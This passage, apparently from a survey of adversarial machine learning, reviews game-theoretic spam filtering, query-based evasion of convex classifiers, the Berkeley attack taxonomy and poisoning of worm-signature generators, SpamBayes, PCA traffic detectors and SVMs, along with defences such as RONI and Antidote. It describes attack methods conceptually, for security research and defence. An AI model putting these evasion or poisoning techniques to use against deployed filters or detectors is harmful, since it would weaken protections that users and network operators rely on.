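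Planning for the worst case can make a filter too cautious, because a spammer's goal of making money is not the exact opposite of the designer's goal. In *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (2009), Brückner and Scheffer studied games in which the two sides have different goals and move at the same time. They identified conditions for a unique Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. But a spammer who tests messages against a filter moves after the designer. Brückner and Scheffer therefore used a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower sees it before responding, in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (2011). The designer leads by choosing the filter weights that will perform best on the mail that rational senders would write in response. The senders' loss combines a penalty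 for blocked mail with a penalty for changing their messages.

Brückner and Scheffer trained each filter on 400 early messages and tested it on later mail from four collections. The best Stackelberg filter significantly outperformed a standard support vector machine in 69 comparisons and lost in 6. It won only 16 comparisons against the Nash filter and lost 14, so planning for an opponent mattered much more than who moved first. The advantage over ordinary filters shrank as the training set grew, and it was small in a collection that covered only about three months. None of the later spam was a response to these filters, so the experiment measures how well they handled changing mail and provides little evidence of how they would perform against an opponent who had studied them.

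*Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries* (Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton, 2010) reversed the order, making the attacker the leader. Brückner and Scheffer objected that attackers do not reveal their changes before the designer has to commit to a filter. But the 2010 paper models a different stage, in which the designer has chosen what to measure before the game begins and retunes the classifier after seeing how the attacker responds.

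Researchers wanted to know how a classifier would perform once neither the attacker nor the designer had any reason to change strategy. One example is a detector that looks for hijacked computers by counting the emails each one sends. The attacker reduces the number until sending fewer would bring no further benefit, and the designer cannot lower the threshold without wrongly flagging too many ordinary users. If too much spam still gets out, adjusting the threshold will not help, and the designer has to measure something else.

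### Evasion without reverse engineering

For numerical features, Lowd and Meek's attacker estimates the filter's weights before choosing a disguise. In *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues showed this step is unnecessary. They studied classifiers for which either the blocked region or the accepted region is convex, meaning a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. Linear filters qualify, as do anomaly detectors that accept everything within a sphere around normal data.

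Suppose the blocked region is convex and the cost of changing a message is the sum of the costs of changing each feature. The messages within cost c of the ideal spam then form a diamond-like shape with two corners for each of the D features. The attacker queries the corners. If the filter blocks all of them, it also blocks everything between them, because the blocked region is convex, so any message that gets through must cost more than c. If the filter accepts a corner, the attacker has found a message that gets through at cost c. The attacker then adjusts c and repeats the test until the upper and lower limits on the minimum cost are close enough. The best version of this method needs on the order of L + D√L queries, where L is the number of steps in a binary search for the right cost, while Lowd and Meek's method needs on the order of LD.

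Evasion is much harder when the accepted region is the convex one, because the filter can block every corner and still accept a point between them. Nelson and colleagues gave a randomised method for this case that needs on the order of D⁵ queries, where D is the number of features, ignoring logarithmic factors. That is polynomial, but 100 features would already require about 10 billion queries. Classifiers with more complicated boundaries remained an open problem, although gradient-based attacks later evaded many of them without guaranteeing that they had found the smallest change that would work.

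In the 2010 position paper *Classifier Evasion*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues listed the remaining differences between the theory and a real attack. In a real attack, each query has to be an actual email, and some combinations of features correspond to no email. The filter's feedback can also contain more than a yes or no. If a linear filter reveals its numerical score, an attacker can work out all its weights with D + 1 queries, which is why a match score helps an attacker so much in a biometric system. Researchers later studied this kind of copying as a separate attack, called model extraction.

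### Training data outside the game

Later threat models kept three quantities from this work: the cost of altering an input, the attacker's knowledge of the model, and the number of queries the attacker can make. The work mostly left out attacks on training. Dalvi and colleagues explicitly assumed that the spammer had not tampered with the original training set, and Nelson and colleagues assumed that the filter does not change while the attacker is querying it.

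Researchers already knew that real filters could be tampered with in this way. In March 2004, Stern, Mason and Shepherd described, in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, spam that contains common English words so that the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam. Graham-Cumming called attacks that get spam delivered type I and attacks that cause false positives type II. He also tested a type I attack that corrupts what the filter learns.

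Graham-Cumming sent a self-training filter many spams, each containing a single made-up word. In a filter like Graham's, a word that occurs in 400 of 4,000 spams and 20 of 4,000 legitimate messages has a spam probability of 0.91. After 40,000 one-word spams, the same word occurs in only 400 of 44,000 spams, and its spam probability drops to 0.48. In Graham-Cumming's test, 341,700 extra messages lowered the share of spam caught from 99.8% to just under 97%, which let 101 of 3,417 real spams through. The attack required far too many messages to be practical, and deleting rare words from the filter's database would stop it. None of the games described here includes this kind of attack, because their spammers do not send mail to change what the filter learns.

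## The three-axis classification of 2006 and its revision in 2011

In March 2006, Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published a taxonomy that covers attacks on both training data and finished classifiers. Their main example was a network intrusion detector, a program that labels network events as normal or as intrusions. They used "attack" only for attempts to manipulate the learning system, and "intrusion" for break-ins to the computers it protects. Someone might attack a detector to clear the way for a later intrusion.

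### Three axes and eight cells

The influence axis separates causative attacks, which alter training through the training data, from exploratory attacks, which do not affect training but discover information by other means, such as sending test inputs or analysing the system offline.

The security violation axis separates integrity attacks, which get the system to accept intrusions, from availability attacks. In the 2006 version, an availability attack causes enough errors, counting both false negatives and false positives, to make the system unusable.

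Specificity runs from targeted attacks, which concern one input or a few, to indiscriminate attacks, which seek any error of the right kind. Barreno and colleagues described this axis as a continuous spectrum, but treating each axis as a choice between two options gives eight cells. The spam examples below mostly follow scenarios that Barreno and colleagues published in 2010. The last column lists the defences that the 2006 paper matched to each cell.

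| Influence | Violation | Specificity | Example | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causative | Integrity | Targeted | Send harmless mail containing the words of one planned spam, so that the filter learns to accept it | Regularization, randomization |
| Causative | Integrity | Indiscriminate | Do the same for a spam with many versions, any of which may get through | Regularization |
| Causative | Availability | Targeted | Send spam containing the words of a competitor's invoice, so that the filter learns to block the invoice | Regularization, randomization |
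| Causative | Availability | Indiscriminate | Send spam full of ordinary words, so that the filter learns to block most real mail | Regularization |
| Exploratory | Integrity | Targeted | Reword one particular spam until it passes | Information hiding, randomization |
| Exploratory | Integrity | Indiscriminate | Try many different spams and use whichever passes | Information hiding |
| Exploratory | Availability | Targeted | Forge one person's address as the sender of a spam campaign, so that bounced messages and angry replies bury that person's real mail | Information hiding |
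| Exploratory | Availability | Indiscriminate | Do the same to any of an organisation's inboxes | Information hiding |

Regularization adds a penalty for complicated classifiers to the usual training problem. The system then minimises

Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λJ(f)

where J(f) grows with the complexity of the classifier f, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. A larger λ gives an attacker's data less influence over the result, but it does the same to legitimate data. Randomization makes the position of the decision boundary less predictable. This mainly hinders an attacker who has to move the boundary past one particular point, and it raises the ordinary error rate. Information hiding means keeping the training data, the features or the boundary secret. Barreno and colleagues assumed that the learning algorithm itself would be public.

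They called all these defences speculative. They also suggested some that are not in their table, such as testing the detector on known intrusions after each retraining. Another was to trick attackers into believing a certain intrusion would get through, so that a sudden rise in its use would reveal the attackers.

### The cost of moving a detector

The 2006 paper also calculated how much work one causative attack would take. The target is a simple outlier detector that learns from normal data. It centres a hypersphere (a sphere in any number of dimensions) of fixed radius R on the mean of its training points, then accepts points inside the hypersphere and flags the rest. When it retrains, it adds the points it has accepted to its training data and recalculates the mean.

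The attacker wants the detector to accept a point G that lies well outside the sphere, which makes this a causative, targeted attack on integrity. Sending G repeatedly would not work, because the detector never trains on points it has flagged. The attacker instead submits points on the edge of the accepted region, as in the poisoning of face templates. Here, the points lie where the line from the centre to G crosses that edge, and each one moves the centre towards G.

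Suppose the detector starts with N points. The first attack point moves the centre by R/(N + 1), the second by R/(N + 2), and so on. After M attack points, the total shift D, measured in radii, is

D = 1/(N + 1) + 1/(N + 2) + … + 1/(N + M) ≤ ln(1 + M/N)

and rearranging gives the bound

M ≥ N(e^D − 1)

This derivation follows Kloft and Laskov's *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010). With N = 1,000, shifting the centre by one radius takes at least 1,719 attack points, by two radii 6,390, and by three 19,086. Each further radius multiplies the total training data by e, about 2.72, because all the earlier points slow the centre's movement. A shift of three radii is necessary only if G lies three radii beyond the edge of the sphere, or four from its original centre.

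These figures assume that the detector retrains after every point. In Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, a dissertation by one of the 2006 authors, the attack takes place over T retrainings, and the bound becomes

M ≥ N[(1 − D/T)^(−T) − 1]

With only ten retrainings, the same shift of three radii takes about 34,400 points. Points that arrive together all sit on the same edge, so the attacker can't use the movement they cause until the next round.

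Several assumptions favour the attacker, who knows the algorithm, the features and the detector's current state, can place a point anywhere, and supplies all the new data once the attack begins. Other assumptions favour the defender, since the detector starts with N points that the attacker did not supply and never discards old data. Without the initial points, the lower limit on the number of attack points falls to e^(D − 1), or 8 points for a shift of three radii. Nelson called both the retraining policy and the attacker's total control unrealistic, and noted that a detector that keeps all its data adapts more and more slowly to legitimate changes.

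Kloft and Laskov showed that an attacker needs fewer points if the detector keeps a fixed number of points n, dropping one whenever it adds one, because its centre never becomes harder to move. Under the simplest replacement rule, each attack point shifts the centre by R/n, so the attacker needs only nD points. For n = 1,000 and D = 3, that is 3,000 points, compared with 19,086 if the detector keeps every point. A face template that updates by a constant fraction after each login has the same weakness.

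They then removed the attacker's total control. Suppose a share ν of the new points comes from the attacker and the rest are normal points that average out at the original centre. The further the centre has moved, the harder the normal points pull it back. The two forces balance when νR = (1 − ν)DR, so the expected shift can't exceed

D = ν/(1 − ν)

An attacker who supplies 5% of the data can expect to move the centre by at most about 0.05 radii, however long the attack lasts. Moving it three radii would take 75% of the data. This calculation assumes that the detector keeps accepting all normal points after the sphere moves, an assumption that Kloft and Laskov dropped later in their analysis. Even so, it suggests that a steady supply of legitimate data can protect a detector that must discard old data.

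### The attacker and defender as players

By May 2008, the group had turned the taxonomy into a game with costs, which Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, described in a dissertation. The journal article of 2010 sets out the moves:

1. The defender chooses a learning procedure H.
2. The attacker chooses a procedure A_E for producing the data that the finished classifier will meet. In a causative attack, the attacker also chooses a procedure A_T for influencing the training data.
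3. The procedure H produces a classifier f from the training data.
4. The classifier f labels the evaluation data, and the players add up the cost C(x, f(x), y) over every input x with true class y.

The influence axis determines which moves the attacker has, while the other two axes determine the costs. False negatives have high costs in an integrity attack, and false positives usually do in an availability attack. In a targeted attack, the high costs are concentrated on a few inputs. For example, if the attacker wants to block a competitor's invoice, the cost C is high when the filter labels that invoice as spam and close to zero for other mail.

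In the spam game of Dalvi and colleagues, the adversary-aware filter is one step ahead of the spammer. Barreno and colleagues pointed out that in the Berkeley game, by contrast, A_E can depend on f, so the attacker may respond to the classifier that the defender deploys. For simplicity, they assumed that the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. They used the game mainly to describe attacks and did not work out each side's best strategy.

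They drew on existing theory for repeated play. A defender can combine the predictions of several classifiers, called experts, and give more weight to those that have done well so far. An attacker then has to find inputs that defeat the whole set of experts. The defender's regret is the difference between the combined system's losses and those of the best single expert in hindsight. Some versions of this game have methods whose average regret approaches zero over many rounds, even if an adversary chooses the data. But low regret is of little use if even the best expert performs badly.

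The 2010 article also sorted ten earlier works into the eight cells. Seven of them appear under both targeted and indiscriminate attacks, so specificity did little to distinguish the works. Specificity matters more for defence. For instance, a filter can reject training messages that reduce its overall accuracy, but this test may miss an attack that affects only one future message.

The only work listed under exploratory availability was a study of denial-of-service attacks, which flood a computer with traffic whether or not it uses machine learning. Barreno and colleagues suspected that attackers without control over training had easier ways to deny service. They suggested two attacks that would involve the learning system. An attacker could send intrusions that seem to come from a legitimate computer, so that the system blocks that computer, or send many images to a spam filter that analyses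 them slowly.

Kloft and Laskov's example of this class was a "red herring" attack, in which junk data sets off false alarms. The Berkeley group used the same name for a different attack, a causative integrity attack on software that learns to recognise computer worms.

Barreno also used the taxonomy's sparse cells to look for areas that researchers had neglected, which led to the group's causative availability attacks on the spam filter SpamBayes.

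### Privacy as a third violation

In 2011, Huang and colleagues added privacy to the security violation axis. In a privacy violation, the attacker obtains information from the learning system that compromises the secrecy or privacy of its users. Huang and colleagues wrote that the original taxonomy had not captured these violations, and discussed them separately because privacy violations differ in kind from classification errors.

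In 2006, Barreno and colleagues had already noted that knowing a decision boundary might allow an attacker to infer confidential information about the training set. The 2010 article raised a similar concern about spam filters. But both versions of the taxonomy treated learning about the system mostly as preparation for getting something past it, and neither had a category for an attacker who wanted only the confidential information.

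Privacy attacks can also be exploratory or causative. In an exploratory attack, the attacker queries a model to learn about its training data. In a causative attack, the attacker supplies part of the training data to make the model reveal something about the rest.

As a standard of protection, Huang and colleagues used differential privacy, a concept that the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork had introduced in 2006. Take two databases that differ in a single record. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair D₁ and D₂ and every possible output t,

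ln [Pr(M(D₁) = t) / Pr(M(D₂) = t)] ≤ ε

With ε = 0.1, changing one person's record can make any output at most about 10.5% more likely. Designers usually achieve this by adding random noise, either to the result or to the training problem. The noise makes the result less accurate.

To show how strong the guarantee is, Huang and colleagues imagined an attacker who has unlimited computing power and knows every record except one. The attacker simulates how M would respond for each possible value of the missing record and compares the simulations with M's real responses. If ε is small enough, the simulations for different values differ by less than the sampling error, and the attack will probably fail unless the attacker can make very many queries. The same protection holds in the causative version, where the attacker chooses all the other records.

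The 2011 definition concerns the users and the data behind a model. It fits less well when someone copies a company's model to avoid paying for it, because the victim is then the model's owner and the copying may not leak any personal information.

### Classifying three attacks

Graham-Cumming's flood of one-word spam messages is a causative attack because the filter trains on the messages. It violates integrity because more spam then reaches the inbox, and it is indiscriminate because the attacker doesn't care which spam gets through.

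Lowd and Meek's search for good words is exploratory, because the attacker tests messages against a filter that does not retrain on them. It is again an integrity attack, because its purpose is to get spam accepted. The attack is targeted if the spammer uses the words to disguise one chosen advertisement, and indiscriminate if the spammer uses a list that works for almost any spam. The 2010 survey lists the work under both categories.

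Hill-climbing against a fingerprint or face matcher is exploratory too, since the attacker reads match scores and does not change the stored template. An attacker who wants to log in as the victim violates integrity, and the attack is targeted because the attacker needs access to one particular person's account. But an attacker might use the same procedure to reconstruct the victim's face. That violates privacy, a category the taxonomy lacked before 2011. The classification therefore depends on the attacker's purpose, which an observer may not be able to infer from the queries alone.

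### Objections to the scheme

One problem is that "exploratory" covers two different activities. A spammer who sends test messages to learn how a filter works is exploring it, but one who rewords a message by guesswork and sends it to a million people is only trying to evade it. The group defined exploratory attacks in 2006 as discovering information, in 2010 as exploiting misclassifications, and in 2011 as discovering information again, this time including information about the training data.

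The 2010 article partly deals with this. It treats probing (sending queries to learn about a classifier) as an optional part of the attacker's procedure A_E, and notes that an attacker who already knows enough can skip it. It also discusses defences against probing separately. Giving an attacker less or false feedback helps only if the attacker relies on feedback. But the article keeps the two activities in one class. NIST's current taxonomy avoids the problem by using "evasion" for altered inputs and separate terms for attempts to extract information.

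The taxonomy also has no axis for what the attacker knows, although the group recognised its importance. In 2006 they asked whether exploratory attacks become trivial for an attacker with full knowledge, and which attacks remain possible without any. Huang and colleagues discussed the attacker's knowledge alongside the taxonomy, dividing it into knowledge of the learning algorithm, the features and the data. They also distinguished attackers who can insert a few data points of any kind from attackers who can alter many points slightly. A spammer can write any message but controls only some of the mail, while someone adding traffic to a network can change many measurements but cannot remove existing traffic.

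Leaving the attacker's knowledge off the axes keeps the classification small. The 2011 version has twelve cells, and adding a yes-or-no answer for each of the three kinds of knowledge would turn them into 96. But two attacks in the same cell can differ greatly in difficulty. For example, an attack that needs a copy of the training data shares a cell with one that needs only a dictionary. Researchers at the University of Cagliari later made the attacker's knowledge a standard part of the threat model.

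A causative attacker influences training, whatever else the attacker does. In the game, this attacker chooses both A_T and A_E and can coordinate them, so the two-way division between causative and exploratory also covers attacks that require access during both training and use. But the label "causative" doesn't show whether control over training is enough. To make a spam filter block a competitor's invoice, an attacker only has to corrupt the training data, because the competitor will send the invoice anyway. A backdoor attack, by contrast, usually needs access at both stages.

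The definitions of integrity and availability require one harmful class and one harmless class. Barreno and colleagues restricted their analysis to such systems and left classifiers with more classes for future work. If an image classifier mistakes a cat for a dog, neither "false negative" nor "false positive" describes the error until someone decides which of the two classes is harmful.

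## Poisoning of worm-signature generators, spam filters and anomaly detectors

Moving the Berkeley group's hypersphere takes thousands of attack points. Between 2006 and 2012, researchers poisoned more realistic systems, often with far fewer points. Theorists had already worked out how much malicious data any learner can withstand, and their limit is useful for judging the later experiments.

### A limit on malicious training data

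Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied a learner that asks for examples of two classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. With probability β, an adversary replaces each example with anything it chooses. The adversary knows the correct rule, the distribution of the data and the learner's internal state. Kearns and Li showed that the learner can reliably keep its error rate on each class below ε only if β is below ε/(1 + ε). For an error rate of 5%, this limit is about 4.8%, and more data or computing power does not raise it.

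The proof constructs two situations that look identical to the learner. In the first, newsletters are spam and invoices are legitimate. Newsletters make up 5% of spam and advertisements the other 95%, and the adversary adds invoices to the spam examples. In the second, newsletters and invoices swap roles. If the adversary controls one example in 21 (4.8%), the spam examples contain the same mixture both times: one part newsletters, one part invoices and 19 parts advertisements. The adversary does the same with the legitimate examples. The learner can therefore only guess which situation it is in, and a wrong guess misclassifies 5% of each class.

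A learner can do slightly better if its classifier makes random choices. *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* (1999) shows that this raises the limit to 2ε/(1 + 2ε), or 9.1% for an error rate of 5%. In the example, a classifier that tosses a coin for every newsletter and invoice gets only half of them wrong.

A learner can sometimes tolerate much less malicious data if it sees examples of only one class. A conjunction, for example, is a rule that puts an input in a class only if it has every feature on a list. To learn conjunctions with an error rate of ε from examples of that class alone, the malicious share of the data must be less than ε/(n − 1), where n is the number of possible features. With 101 features and an error rate of 5%, the limit is 0.05%.

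These are worst-case limits for learners that must handle any distribution of data, and a learner may do better on a particular one. Kearns and Li also proved that if β is below ε/4, the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples will be accurate enough, given enough examples, although finding that rule may take an impractical amount of computing time.

### Misleading worm-signature generators

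A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another over a network. Network filters block worms by looking for signatures, which are patterns of bytes that identify a worm. In 2005, Newsome, Karp and Song presented Polygraph, which automatically generates signatures for polymorphic worms, whose code changes with every copy. Even these worms usually need some fixed strings of bytes to exploit a flaw in their victims' software.

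Polygraph compares a pool of suspicious traffic with a pool of innocuous traffic and picks out strings of bytes, called tokens. Its conjunction signatures block traffic that contains every token shared by the suspicious samples. Its Bayes signatures score each token by how much more often it occurs in suspicious traffic than in innocuous traffic, and block anything whose total score exceeds a threshold.

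In *Paragraph*, Newsome, Karp and Song (2006) attacked Polygraph, the signature generator they had published a year earlier. In their red herring attack, the worm's author puts useless tokens into every early copy of the worm, and Polygraph includes them in the conjunction signature. The author then drops one of these tokens, so new copies no longer match. When Polygraph collects such a copy and corrects the signature, the author drops another. With 400 useless tokens, the worm keeps evading detection until Polygraph has collected 400 samples.

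The damage depends on how far the worm spreads in the meantime. Suppose it contacts addresses at random and Polygraph monitors L of them. If every copy gets past the signature, then by the time Polygraph has collected s samples the worm has infected a share of the vulnerable machines equal to about

1 − e^(−s/L)

Newsome and colleagues modelled a million vulnerable machines and 1,000 monitored addresses. They assumed that five samples are enough to stop an ordinary polymorphic worm, which has infected about 0.5% of the machines by the time those samples are collected. The red herring worm infects 33%. The model assumes that every filter receives each new signature instantly, so in practice the red herring worm would probably infect more machines.

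A simpler version of the attack doesn't require the worm's author to watch for new signatures. Each copy of the worm includes each of the 400 tokens with probability p. After s samples, about 400pˢ tokens have appeared in every sample and become part of the signature. With p = 0.995 and s = 200, that is about 147 tokens, and only 48% of new copies contain them all, so the signature misses the other 52%.

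Staying within Kearns and Li's limit does not protect Polygraph, because the worm's author writes every worm sample it learns from and changes the worm after training. All the samples are correctly labelled, so checking the labels would not help.

Bayes signatures resist red herrings because Polygraph sets their threshold using innocuous traffic, which the extra tokens do not affect. The tokens only raise the worm's score. But Bayes signatures are vulnerable to what Newsome and colleagues called the correlated outlier attack. The attacker chooses tokens that occur together in a small share of innocuous traffic and puts some of them in each copy of the worm.

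Suppose ten such tokens all occur in the same 5% of innocent traffic, and each worm contains three of them, chosen at random. Each token is then six times as common in worms as in innocent traffic. A worm's three tokens multiply its score by 6³, or 216, but the ten tokens in one of those innocent requests multiply its score by 6¹⁰, or about 60 million. The worm will score lower than that request unless the worm's essential bytes occur in fewer than about one in 280,000 innocent samples. If it does score lower, Polygraph has to block that 5% of innocent traffic or let every worm through.

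### Deliberate noise and allergy attacks

Polygraph's designers had reported that it could tolerate a suspicious pool in which at least 80% of the samples were not worms. Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006), in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, showed that 50% is enough to defeat it if an attacker designs the noise. Their worm sends each copy of itself with a fake that resembles the copy but lacks the bytes needed to exploit the victim. Systems that collect everything sent to a decoy computer, or everything sent by a machine that has been scanning the network, will collect both.

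To filter out noise, Polygraph groups suspicious samples before generating conjunction signatures. It repeatedly merges the groups whose shared tokens together appear least often in innocent traffic. The attacker therefore gives each worm sample and its matching fake their own shared random strings, which are even rarer in innocent traffic than the worm's essential bytes. Polygraph then pairs each worm sample with its fake and generates a signature that fits only that pair.

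To attack Polygraph's Bayes signatures, Perdisci and colleagues chose text that occurs in a modest share of innocent web requests, such as "Firefox/0.10.1", which appeared in 12.2% of them. They cut it into overlapping nine-character pieces and scattered these through the fakes. Polygraph counts each piece as separate evidence, so an innocent request with the full text gets six scores instead of one. With ten worms and ten fakes in the pool, no threshold gave a useful signature. Polygraph was not publicly available, so the researchers tested their own version of it.

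One defence is taint analysis, which runs the vulnerable software in a monitored environment and checks whether incoming data take control of it. This keeps fake samples out of the suspicious pool, but it slows a server considerably, and Perdisci and colleagues considered it ineffective against worms that attack the operating system. It also does not stop red herring attacks, because those samples are real worms.

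Chung and Mok used a similar weakness to block legitimate traffic. Their target, Autograph, identifies machines that seem to be infected and then generates signatures from their traffic. In the allergy attack, as Barreno describes it, a machine under the attacker's control scans the network so that Autograph treats it as infected, and then sends traffic that imitates legitimate requests to a chosen service. From this traffic, Autograph generates a signature that also blocks the real requests.

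These attacks exploit details of particular systems, but in *Limits of Learning-based Signature Generation*, Venkataraman and colleagues showed that any system that extracts signatures from such patterns has fundamental limits to its accuracy if an attacker can make misleading tokens look enough like the real ones.

### Attacks on SpamBayes

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) studied attacks on SpamBayes, a spam filter in public use with more than 700,000 downloads. The attacker sends emails that the victim correctly marks as spam and later uses to retrain the filter.

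SpamBayes gives each word a raw score with Graham's formula, but without the factor of 2 in favour of legitimate mail or the limits of 0.01 and 0.99. It then pulls the scores of rare words towards a default value. For a new message, it selects up to 150 words with the most decisive scores and combines them using Fisher's method, a statistical procedure for combining independent tests. This produces a number H* that is high when the words suggest spam and another, S*, that is high when they suggest legitimate mail. The message's score is

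I = (1 + H* − S*)/2

By default, SpamBayes labels a message legitimate if I is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between.

In the dictionary attack, every attack email contains tens of thousands of words. Suppose the training data contain 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a rare word occurs in five of the legitimate ones and no spam. After 101 attack emails, the word's raw score rises from 0 to 0.95. The score of a common word that occurs in 2,000 legitimate messages and 500 spams rises only from 0.20 to 0.23. Any one rare word is unlikely to appear in the victim's next email, but as Huang and colleagues point out, several such words probably will.

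Nelson and colleagues tested the attack with 10,000 training messages, half of them spam. The most effective practical version used 90,000 words from online discussions, which include slang and misspellings that a dictionary lacks. When attack emails made up 1% of the training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. However, the attack emails were so long that, at 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the other mail combined.

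Kearns and Li's more encouraging result suggests much of this damage was avoidable. The 101 emails made up about 2% of the spam examples. With that much malicious data, a learner with enough examples and computing time could in principle keep its error rate to about 8%, if one of the rules available to it separated spam from legitimate mail perfectly. SpamBayes did much worse because it scores each word separately, so one long message can change tens of thousands of scores.

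The focused attack blocks one particular future email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing words that the bid will probably include. With a training set of 5,000 messages and 300 attack emails, guessing 30% of the words changed the classification of 60% of the targeted emails.

The number of attack emails needed is less certain. Nelson and colleagues reported that SpamBayes misclassified 32% of the targets when the attacker sent 100 emails and guessed half the words correctly. Barreno's dissertation, from the following month, gives nearly 100% for the same number of attack emails and the same inbox size.

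### Rejecting harmful training messages

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which tests each message before the filter learns from it:

1. Train one filter on 20 messages, and another on the same 20 plus the candidate.
2. Test both filters on 50 other messages with known labels.
3. Repeat this with five random samples, and reject the candidate if it causes too many extra errors on average.

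Each dictionary email caused the filter to misclassify at least 6.8 additional legitimate messages on average, compared with at most 4.4 for ordinary spam. A threshold between these values caught every dictionary email in the experiment and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam emails. But RONI could not distinguish focused attack emails from other spam, because they affect the classification of a future message that is not in the test set.

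The RONI defence can also make a filter misclassify more legitimate mail. Huang and colleagues report that a filter trained on 1,000 unscreened messages misclassified 2% of legitimate mail and caught 80% of spam. After RONI removed the training messages it flagged as harmful, the filter misclassified 5% of legitimate mail and caught 87% of spam. This may be a worse result for people who would rather see some spam than lose a real message. RONI also has to train ten small filters for every message it checks.

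Another defence resets the two thresholds after each retraining, on the assumption that a dictionary attack raises the scores of spam and legitimate mail alike. This stopped the filter from labelling any legitimate mail as spam, but it labelled almost all spam "unsure", even when attack emails made up only 1% of the training data. Users would have had to sort most of their spam by hand.

RONI attracted some interest among SpamBayes users. In a 2008 mailing-list exchange titled *interesting paper*, Justin Mason suggested that RONI might be worth implementing against the less targeted attack. Amedee Van Gasse replied that manually training the filter already involved something similar.

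### Boiling-frog poisoning

Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) used poisoning to hide a later attack. Their target was a detector that monitors traffic volume on the links of a large network for surges, such as those caused by a denial-of-service attack. Huang and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, describe the experiment on the Abilene network, where the detector measured 54 links.

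The detector represents the traffic in each time period as a vector y, with one number for each link. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most. Normal traffic mostly varies along a few of these directions, so the detector measures how much of y lies outside them:

r = ‖y − Py‖

where Py is the part of y that the main directions account for. If r is too large, the detector raises an alarm.

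The attacker adds junk traffic, called chaff, along the route of the planned attack. This increases the variation on that route, which tilts PCA's main directions towards the route. If the planned attack has size V and lies at an angle θ to the space of normal traffic, it contributes V sin θ to r. Reducing the angle from 90° to 30° halves the signal that the detector measures.

The researchers compared three attackers with different amounts of knowledge. The first added chaff at random, the second could see the traffic on the link where the chaff entered, and the third knew all present and future traffic, which is impossible in practice. The second attacker increased average traffic on the links by 10%, which raised the share of denial-of-service attacks the detector missed from 3.67% to 28%.

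A sudden burst of chaff might set off an alarm, so in the "boiling frog" version the attacker starts with a little and adds more each week. The detector retrains weekly on the previous week's traffic after removing anything it has flagged, so chaff that gets through one week makes more chaff look normal the next. The tests used weekly growth factors of 1.01, 1.02, 1.05 and 1.15. After ten increases, the amount of chaff is 10% higher at the slowest rate and four times as high at the fastest. The two faster schedules greatly increased the number of missed attacks within a few weeks, while the slower ones took many weeks but were harder to notice.

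The detector learns only from the previous week's data, so older data do not limit how far new data can shift the model. Kloft and Laskov's hypersphere detectors have the same weakness when they keep a fixed number of points.

The defence, called Antidote, replaces variance with the median absolute deviation, which extreme values affect less. This is the median of the values' distances from their own median. For the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, it is 1. If the 100 becomes 1,000, it is still 1, while the variance increases more than a hundredfold. Antidote also uses a more robust threshold. Huang and colleagues report that Antidote greatly reduces the effect of chaff, but warn that methods that assume less about their data may learn less efficiently. Barreno similarly expected that protecting against the worst case would reduce average performance in many applications.

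### Searching for the most damaging example

The attacks on worm detectors and spam filters relied on insight into how each system worked. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, let an algorithm search for the most harmful training example instead. If the attacker adds a point x_c with a chosen label to the training data, the problem is to

maximise L(x_c) = Σ max(0, 1 − yₖ f(xₖ)), where f is the classifier trained on the original data plus x_c

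The sum runs over a separate set of examples xₖ with true classes yₖ, which the attacker uses to measure the damage. Moving x_c changes f, so the attacker retrains the classifier at every step of the search.

The search starts with a copy of a real example, whose label the attacker flips. It then repeats three steps:

1. Retrain the support vector machine with the attack point included.
2. Calculate the direction in which moving the point would increase L fastest.
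3. Move the point a small distance in that direction.

The calculation is possible because the solution of a support vector machine changes smoothly as a training point moves, as long as the same examples still determine the boundary. Small steps help keep those examples the same, and an incremental method updates the classifier without retraining it from scratch. The search stops when L barely increases. It may miss the worst possible point because L can have several peaks.

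Biggio and colleagues tested this on pairs of handwritten digits (7 and 1, 9 and 8, and 4 and 0), training each classifier on 100 images. In the examples they show, adding one image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, a much larger increase than flipping a label alone caused. The search gradually made each added image look more like the digit on its false label, for instance by straightening the bottom of a 7 to resemble a 1.

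These are individual runs on very small training sets, and results varied widely when the researchers repeated the experiment on different samples. The attacker also knew all the training data, which Biggio and colleagues called generally unrealistic, although similar data might serve as a substitute. The most important limitation is that the attacker chose the label. If a trusted person labels the data, the attacker has to find an image that is both harmful and likely to be mislabeled. A test like RONI might catch a point that causes this much general damage, but a defender with only 100 examples would have few to spare for testing.

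### Availability, integrity and real attacks

By 2012, researchers had developed two largely separate kinds of poisoning. Dictionary and allergy attacks damage availability by making a system block legitimate traffic or mail. Red herrings and chaff damage integrity by helping a later attack get through, while the system otherwise seems to work. Later attacks that plant hidden triggers extended the second approach.

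The choice between integrity and availability attacks often depended on who labelled the data. Huang and colleagues thought it would be difficult to trick people into marking spam as legitimate but easier to make them mark a strange message as spam, so they attacked the availability of SpamBayes. The traffic detector used no labels, so either kind of attack was possible. The attack on digit classifiers is harder to categorise because neither a 7 nor a 1 is harmful. It counts as an availability attack only if the term covers any overall loss of accuracy, which is how many later researchers use it.

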